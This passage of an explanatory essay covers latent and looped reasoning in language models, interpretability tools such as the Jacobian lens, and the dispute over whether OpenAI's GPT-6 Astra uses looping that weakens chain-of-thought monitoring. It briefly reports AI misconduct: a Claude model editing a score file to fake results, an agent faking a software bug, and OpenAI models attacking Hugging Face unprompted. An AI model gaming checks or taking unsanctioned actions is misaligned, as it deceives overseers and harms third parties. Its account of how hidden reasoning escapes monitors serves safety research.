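The last row suggests that most of these matches are probably not coincidences. But the other three models mostly held results, not the numbers used to calculate them. Without the numbers from the question, the program found a full solution in only 8% to 17% of their correct answers. The lens also rarely showed plus or multiplication signs, so the researcher has to work out how the numbers are connected.

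The program only works if someone already knows the right solution, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed another method, forward chaining, which doesn't need one. It takes the highest-ranked whole number at each thought and looks for a calculation that could have produced it. Suppose that number is 30 and the proposed step is 10 × 3. If the researcher changes the 10 in the question to 11, the number should become 33. The method makes three such changes for each step.

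In Coconut on GPT-2, the method found a complete trace for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of its three checks, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. Wrong answers had a verified trace less often, by up to 62 percentage points, so a missing trace could be a useful warning that an answer is wrong. The method worked less well on Coconut with the larger Llama model, where the share of verified traces was up to 49 points lower. It was also tested on only 460 problems, chosen so that every number was different and took up a single token.

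These checks change the question rather than changing the thought directly, so they show that a thought tracks a calculation but not that the model uses the thought to produce its answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that it does. Models of both designs were also trained on written solutions, which may be why their thoughts resemble written steps.

### Looking for steps inside a loop

Results for looped models are less consistent. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* tested Huginn on small sums such as (9 + 8) × 2 without letting it write any steps, and it got only 19% right. The researchers then looked at 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. They expected the intermediate result to rise in the rankings before the final answer. Instead, both rose quickly over the first few loops, with the final answer ahead. Around the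 sixth loop the order reversed in most examples, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

Two lenses often gave completely different pictures of the same state in Huginn. One was the ordinary logit lens, and the other, the coda lens, first ran the state through Huginn's two output layers. At one point after the fourth layer of the repeated block, the logit lens gave "inc", "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens gave 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. After the first layer of the block, the logit lens gave numbers and the coda lens gave words like "answer" and "clarification". A researcher using only one lens could easily have decided that Huginn's states were meaningless.

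*Inside the Loop* found much clearer steps in models trained on a task where every step has a known answer. The model reads a shuffled list of links between 16 numbered points, along with a starting point and a number of hops. If the links go from 3 to 11, 11 to 6, 6 to 2, and 2 to 9, then the answer for four hops from 3 is 9. The main model loops four layers eight times and has about 3 million parameters.

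Probes detected the points along the route one after another as the model looped. On eight-hop questions, the model advanced about one hop per loop. A model with an eight-layer block and four loops advanced several hops per loop. One with a two-layer block and 16 loops usually reached the end of the route by the twelfth loop and stayed there.

An ordinary network with 32 separate layers could also learn the task, at a lower learning rate. On four-hop questions, though, probes detected only the starting point in the first 25 layers, and then detected every point on the route between layers 26 and 30. When the researchers trained some of the middle layers to predict the answer directly, the sequence became more gradual. So looping isn't the only way to get readable steps, but here the looped network produced them without this extra training.

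The researchers then tested whether the model used these states. They took a state from a question with the same links but a different starting point, and copied it in while the model was partway through the original question. In two of three training runs, the model always gave the other question's answer if they copied the state in after the second loop or later. In the third training run, this happened from the sixth loop onward.

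Another swap complicates this interpretation. If the state recorded only the current point, moving it into a question with different links should make the model continue along the new links. This happened in only one of five runs of the main model, so the state evidently contains more than the current point or stores it in a form that depends on the original links. In addition, one of the 16-loop models reached the right answer even though the probes never found hops two to seven.

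The results from Huginn and these small models may be compatible. Even in the small models, the logit lens could follow every hop in only one run for each loop count, while probes worked in most runs. The Huginn study used no probes or state swaps. Huginn was also trained on ordinary text with a random number of loops, so its training did less to encourage a fixed number of steps per loop.

*The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (Lam-Muir, 2026) describes a looped model that gives multi-step answers with no readable steps. The model has 30 million parameters and learned 2,000 invented facts. On questions that required a chain of one to ten facts, the correct answer reached the top of the output ranking after one loop for the shortest chains and about four for the longest. By the study's criterion, none of the intermediate names appeared in the output ranking. The answer's typical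 score lead over the next-best token jumped by about 6 to 8 points in one loop, compared with changes of about 0.1 or 0.2 in other loops.

The model may still have used the intermediate facts, since the study looked for them only through the output layer. In the DiscoLoop experiments, by contrast, Fu and colleagues could read the intermediate name after the first loop with almost complete confidence. A lens can therefore reveal much more about one looped model than another, even when the two do similar tasks.

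### Unspoken words in ordinary models

Large language models also do some reasoning without writing it down, and there the evidence for readable steps is stronger. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They developed a tool called the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change to a hidden state would affect the final states at the same position and later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 texts:

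J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J h))

Each layer has its own matrix J. The lens lists the words that a state would tend to make the model output, now or later, across many contexts. If J left the state unchanged, the lens would be the same as the logit lens. Applying J helps most in the earlier layers, where the logit lens often gives nonsense.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed the word "spider", which was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the part of the state associated with "spider" for the part associated with "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 questions with a hidden middle step, similar swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

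The "spider" direction might already contain some of the answer "8", so Gurnee and colleagues checked this by making the swaps at different depths. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth. So the model seems to work out the animal first and then use it to find the number of legs.

They call the set of states that can be built from a few of these word directions the J-space. It accounts for no more than about a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. To find out whether it had a special role, they identified the middle step by a separate method, averaging states from several prompts that implied the same thing. They divided the resulting direction into a J-space part and a remainder, then swapped each one on 90 questions:

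| Part swapped | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| Word directions from the Jacobian lens | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged direction | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

The remainder was by far the larger part, but most of the little effect it had seems to have passed through the J-space.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace theory from neuroscience, which holds that the brain does most of its work in specialised processes that run in parallel, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared store that all of them can use. The J-space is similar in that many different computations can use the same entry. When the researchers replaced the "France" entry with "China", the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent changed to match. But only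 76 of 192 such swaps worked at normal strength, and 101 at double strength. The researchers take no position on whether the models have experiences.

A model can use information that the lens doesn't show, so someone who reads only its J-space can miss part of its reasoning. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in Sonnet 4.5's J-space, the model said that a Spanish passage was in French but still continued it in fluent Spanish. It could also break lines at the right width without any character count appearing in the lens, although the numbers did appear when the researchers asked how long a line was.

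Erasing the strongest J-space contents reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. Performance on GSM8K fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. This supports the idea that chain of thought works as external memory, and suggests that the J-space holds some of the same information when the model can't write out its steps.

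The lens can also reveal what the text leaves out. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 is supposed to improve a system's performance score but edits the score file instead. While it types the false figures, the word "manipulation" appears in the lens.

Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, though some effects were weaker. His review appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Nanda is convinced that models keep intermediate results in some kind of working memory, and thinks the lens is a useful but imperfect way to see it. He expects many false positives, and would use the lens to suggest explanations for a model's behaviour that other methods must then confirm.

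Gurnee and colleagues also say that the lens isn't enough to monitor a model. It shows only concepts that fit in a single token, and it doesn't show how they are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might be part of a correct deduction or just be associated words. A harmful habit could also become so automatic that it bypasses the J-space, as line-breaking does.

It isn't clear how far these findings apply to latent reasoners. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the workspace consists of words because a language model mostly reads and writes words. A looped model still does both, so the same tool might work on it. A model that feeds vectors back to itself for hundreds of steps has less need to keep them close to words. Nanda warns that language-based tools may stop working on models trained extensively in latent reasoning.

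### Are latent reasoners easier to study?

People can arguably read the internal reasoning of some of these models. A looped model uses the same weights on every pass, so researchers can compare its state after one pass with its state after the next. *Inside the Loop* shows how informative this comparison can be in small models.

Another advantage of supervised thoughts is that researchers know what each one was supposed to represent. In LOTUS, training ties every blank position to a particular token of a written solution. The thoughts of Zou and colleagues' hybrid agents also stay very close to words. In an ordinary transformer, researchers have no obvious place to look for the third step of a solution.

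But a readable trace can still be the wrong explanation. In about a quarter to a third of the problems that the Coconut and CODI models got wrong, Dilgren and Wiegreffe's program found a correct solution in the thoughts, but the thoughts encoded an incorrect solution more strongly. Anyone who saw only the correct steps would misunderstand how the model reached its answer.

Training a model's internal thoughts to be readable could make them a less faithful record of its reasoning. The training rewards internal states that decode into the expected steps, but it doesn't guarantee that later computation uses those steps. Decoded thoughts could then have the same problem as written explanations, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

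Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows that training can change the J-space and the model's behaviour together. They trained Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. In a test where an agent had faked a software bug, the model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even though nobody interrupted it. Words such as "honestly" and "truth" became more prominent in its J-space. When the researchers erased the directions for 176 related words, the score went back up to 0.22, so these directions evidently affected the model's behaviour and didn't just reflect it.

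A decoded step deserves trust if changing it changes the answer as predicted, and the same standard applies to written steps. So far, the best evidence on latent reasoners comes from sums and chains of links, where researchers know the right steps in advance. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) addresses the harder problem of detecting misaligned reasoning in continuous thoughts, where there is no worked solution to check against.

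## What is known about looping in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra?

The looped language models that researchers have described in detail are small compared with the leading commercial ones. In September 2026, a news report claimed that OpenAI had used looping in GPT-6 Astra, which it was about to release. The public evidence for this is thin, consisting mainly of one anonymous source and a few statements from OpenAI staff.

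### From the report to the release

The report, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*, appeared on September 1. As Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, recounts, an unnamed source "with knowledge of Astra's development" had told the outlet that the model used recurrent depth, another name for looping. The Information linked the technique to Astra's better performance, and also to a loss of visible reasoning. It added that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible, according to the essay *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, which came out the next day. (Its author also wrote *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*.)

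AI safety researchers reacted within hours. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X the same day that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also said he wanted to prevent "confused reporting" from starting a race towards models that nobody can monitor. He didn't deny that Astra used loops. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred back to his post. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki said OpenAI would share more about the architecture later.

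OpenAI released Astra on September 3. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The promised details don't seem to have followed. Pachocki published an essay on September 6 that discusses monitoring but not Astra's architecture. On September 9, Sebastian Raschka (2026), who writes about the design of language models, still called the looping an unconfirmed but highly likely rumour. As late as December 5, draganover (2026) wrote in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that Astra is "reportedly" a looped transformer.

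### What the GPT-4 comparison allows

A block of 32 layers that runs twice does as many steps between written tokens as 64 separate layers. The essay on Astra's architecture suggests that the looped version might be slightly easier to monitor, because sharing weights restricts what the layers can compute. So we learn little from knowing that a model has loops unless we also know how many times they run.

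For example, suppose GPT-4 has 100 layers. (This is a made-up figure, since OpenAI didn't disclose the real one when it released the model.) Suppose also that a looped model has 10 ordinary layers and a block of 45 that it repeats:

| Loops | Total depth in layers | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 0.55 times |
| 2 | 100 | the same |
| 4 | 190 | 1.9 times |
| 8 | 370 | 3.7 times |
| 32 | 1,450 | 14.5 times |

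This model would still fit Pachocki's description if it used four loops. Using 32 loops would not change its weights, but it could then do far more computation before it had to produce any text.

Depth also depends on the size of the looped block. Huginn is 132 layers deep with 32 loops, while the larger Ouro model reaches 192 layers with four.

The essay guesses that Astra has three or four loops. It assumes that Astra has somewhat fewer separate layers than GPT-4, but probably at least half as many. If the whole stack repeats and the total depth is at most twice GPT-4's, a model with half as many separate layers could have four loops. But as Raschka points out, Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with no loops and twice as many ordinary layers.

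Hashim finds the comparison fairly reassuring. GPT-4 couldn't do much in one pass, which is why later models had to start writing out their reasoning, so a model at most twice as deep should still have to write out much of its own. This is a reasonable inference, but how much a model can do in one pass also depends on its training. A better-trained network can do more with the same number of layers.

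Doubling the depth may also more than double a model's ability to reason silently. Researchers measure this ability with a "no-CoT time horizon", which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete without written reasoning. The essay's author helped to estimate that 1.3 times as many layers doubles this horizon. If that relationship held for loops, a model twice as deep would have a horizon about six times as long. The author isn't very confident in the estimate, which comes from comparing open models that differ in other ways, and expects a loop to add less than the same number of new layers. Schwethelm and colleagues found this for text prediction, where running a block twice helped only about as much as having 1.4 separate blocks.

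Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute doubts that limits on depth offer much protection. After asking experts in circuit complexity, he reported their shared view that such a limit achieves little unless it is very low. He argues that a depth limit in the hundreds is "a fake bound". In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for finding paths between points, for example, two more layers let a transformer handle twice as many points, given enough padding tokens. Even a modest increase in depth can therefore let a network solve much larger problems if it can work on them in parallel. This argument applies to all deep transformers, though, including existing models without loops, which already have around a hundred layers or more.

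### Is a looped model neuralese?

Part of the alarm came from the word "neuralese", which people use in at least two ways. Kahn applies it to the vectors that pass from one loop to the next, because people can't read them as a model can. But the same is true of the vectors that pass between the layers of any transformer, so by this definition every transformer uses some neuralese.

*What is neuralese?* uses the term "neuralese" more narrowly. An ordinary model feeds its output back to itself as words, and neuralese replaces those words with vectors that carry much more information. Coconut does this, and Recycler does it in part. A looped transformer doesn't, because only the sampled word goes back in as input for the next position.

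Looping also does not remove the chain of thought. The looped model Huginn wrote out its steps on maths problems, although Kahn says a looped model writes only its final answer. OpenAI also said before Astra's release that it was deploying the model with additional chain-of-thought monitoring. If Astra does use loops, they change how much it can compute between written tokens.

Fabien Roger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has proposed a numerical test for whether an AI relies mainly on text. To meet it, information must never go through more than 100,000 operations in a row, while the model produces an answer, without passing through words that at least some people can understand. By Roger's count, a forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 operations in a row, so a model could make 250 such passes per token and still meet the test.

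That number depends heavily on what counts as an operation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a finer count, under which a model as deep as Gemma 3 27B could reach 100,000 operations in nine passes. Any rule that limits hidden reasoning by depth would have to specify how to count depth.

### Why some researchers objected

Some critics thought OpenAI had given up visibility it needed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs Guidelight AI Standards, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be "violating one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". He wrote this before Pachocki replied.

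Peter Wildeford, policy director of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, called the reported change "potentially reckless". In July 2026, several OpenAI models had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Wildeford told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened.

Several other experts told Kahn that Astra's release could make the technique normal and lead competitors to take it further, though Astra's own reasoning wasn't necessarily the problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further, others might". Kokotajlo asked him to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability, and said it would need careful technical specifications as well as political will.

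Raschka thought the alarm was misplaced. In a short reply posted a few hours before Pachocki's, he argued that reusing layers adds computation before the next token, as new layers would, and doesn't suppress written reasoning. A model with more internal computation may need fewer written steps, but this also happens when a company makes an ordinary model larger.

In his longer article, Raschka gives the example of GPT-5.6 Luna, which is smaller than GPT-5.6 Sol and uses about 80% more tokens to reach similar performance. He doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable because it uses fewer tokens. Astra in turn uses fewer tokens than Sol at the same accuracy. He thinks the most likely explanation is that better models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less.

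Raschka's argument is convincing as a comparison between loops and layers, but it doesn't show that either is harmless, since a larger ordinary model could also do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Shorter written reasoning could mean that a model tried fewer wrong approaches or that it did the same work internally, and the number of tokens isn't enough to tell which.

### Are loops easier to scale up than layers?

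The main reply to Raschka is that a developer can add loops more easily than layers. Adding layers to an ordinary model makes training slower and more expensive, and the number of layers is fixed afterwards. A looped model can be trained with a few loops and then perhaps run with many more, with little or no fine-tuning. The essay on Astra's architecture therefore argues that looped models are more worrying overall, even though there is no reason to worry more about a looped model than an ordinary one of the same maximum depth. It predicts that if someone builds a model whose hidden reasoning runs to 10,000 operations in a row, that model will be looped.

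Greenblatt made a similar point after Pachocki's reply. The statement about GPT-4, he wrote, would be true even if Astra had a "dial" that OpenAI had set low for now and could easily turn up. He wanted to know three things:

- whether OpenAI could run Astra at a much greater depth, perhaps after a tiny amount of fine-tuning, and get correspondingly better performance;
- whether Astra was unusually good at reasoning without writing, compared with the trend in earlier models;
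- whether the new design made it natural to increase depth massively in a future training run.

If Astra has only a few loops and more of them wouldn't help much, Greenblatt would be far less concerned.

Results from smaller models suggest that such a dial would have a limited useful range without more training. Ouro got worse, and Parcae hardly improved, when they ran more loops than in training. The dial would be more useful if OpenAI had trained Astra over a wide range of loop counts, as Huginn's developers did with their model, but nobody outside the company can check whether it did.

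Greenblatt's third concern is that a developer could train a new model with more loops from the start. So far, published models have tended toward fewer loops. Huginn averaged 32 in training and Ouro used four. Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026, uses two, according to a literature summary that Anthropic's Claude Fable wrote for the essay's author.

Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model released the same month, also runs its 22 layers twice. Raschka reports that its developers tried more passes, which gave small gains but slowed training and made it less stable. Even with two passes, the model learned only about 75% as much from each token of training text as a standard architecture would.

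The computation required is one reason to stop at two loops. Kahn writes that looped models can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, but this is misleading as a description of the computation needed to run them, since looping saves memory and not arithmetic. When *SMELT* held computation, parameters and cache size roughly equal, looping the middle half of the network twice saved an estimated 6.8% to 18% of training compute. That saving is enough to explain why a company might want two loops, but it isn't much reason to want fifty.

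These models are much smaller than Astra, and most of the experiments behind them measured how well they predict text. The balance could be different for a model trained mainly to solve long problems, so the trend towards fewer loops is encouraging, but companies may not follow it.

### What the 2025 paper asked of developers

Many of the people in this argument, including Pachocki, Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Irving, had co-written *Chain of Thought Monitorability* a year earlier with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations.

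Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why people can learn something from a model's written reasoning. Some tasks need more consecutive steps than a single pass can perform, so the model has to write some of those steps down. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning out of habit, which further training could remove. Monitoring is more reliable when the model has to write, but extra depth reduces the number of tasks that require it. Korbak and colleagues warned about this in 2025, citing Coconut and Huginn as designs that might not need to put any of their reasoning into words.

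It then asked developers to create good tests of monitorability, publish the results in the system cards for new models, and consider the results when deciding whether to train or release a model. For example, developers might consider whether to go ahead with a new architecture "that does not have monitorable CoT" and, if they deploy the model, explain the decision in its system card.

OpenAI has done some of this by publishing a set of tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* in December 2025 and disclosing that Astra had become harder to monitor. But the overview it published with Astra doesn't mention the architecture. OpenAI could reply that the example doesn't apply because Astra still writes a chain of thought that people can monitor to some extent. That would be a fair reading of the wording, but outsiders can't judge whether a change of architecture was small enough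 to leave out unless OpenAI describes it.

The paper is also less strict than Adler's talk of a red line suggests. It recommends that companies weigh monitorability against other considerations, and warns that a firm commitment to preserve the chain of thought in its current form could hinder better safety methods.

In Europe, companies don't decide entirely for themselves whether to report on monitorability. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) explains that under the European Union's code of practice, developers file a report on it with the EU's AI Office. Regulators may therefore learn more about Astra than the public has.

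### Would monitoring have become harder anyway?

Pachocki agrees that the chain of thought is becoming less reliable as a way to monitor models. In his first reply, he called the technique fragile and said it was getting worse "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". He gave three of these reasons in *An Alien Mind* (2026), the essay he published after the release:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AIs and the use of tools. OpenAI tries not to train the reasoning itself to look good, but it has to supervise many of these interactions, so the two are becoming harder to separate.
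- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and influencing it.
- Better pretraining makes models much more capable even when they write no reasoning at all.

Gizmodo reports that Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 paper and then at OpenAI, attributed the drop in Astra's monitorability to the models becoming more intelligent and not to "architecture changes". To test this, researchers would have to compare Astra with a model that had the same training but a standard architecture.

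*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) independently supports Pachocki's more general point. It reports that in the frontier models that the UK AI Security Institute tests before release, many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected. One company's use of loops is unlikely to explain a trend this broad.

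OpenAI's research gives architecture a larger role than Pachocki's comments in September might suggest. On November 10, Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues (2026) published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, with Pachocki as a senior author. They studied two indirect measures of monitorability, namely how well a model can reason without written steps and how much control it has over what it writes in its chain of thought.

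Models reasoned better without written steps when their base model had lower perplexity, meaning that it predicted text better. Some changes to the architecture also helped. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

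The result for perplexity supports Pachocki, because it implies that a company's models could become somewhat harder to monitor without any change in architecture. A model can't write notes before predicting the next word of a web page, so it has to do whatever reasoning the prediction requires in one pass. Training it to predict better probably also makes it better at this silent reasoning. The result for architecture partly supports the critics, since some designs make the problem worse. Wang and colleagues don't say which designs in their summary, so the study doesn't confirm that Astra has loops.

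Draganover collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without a chain of thought, and wants all the leading companies to publish how the two are related in their own models, as OpenAI has done. These figures could help answer Greenblatt's second question. If looping improves a model's internal reasoning beyond the gains that come with better prediction, the model should do better without a chain of thought than its perplexity would suggest.
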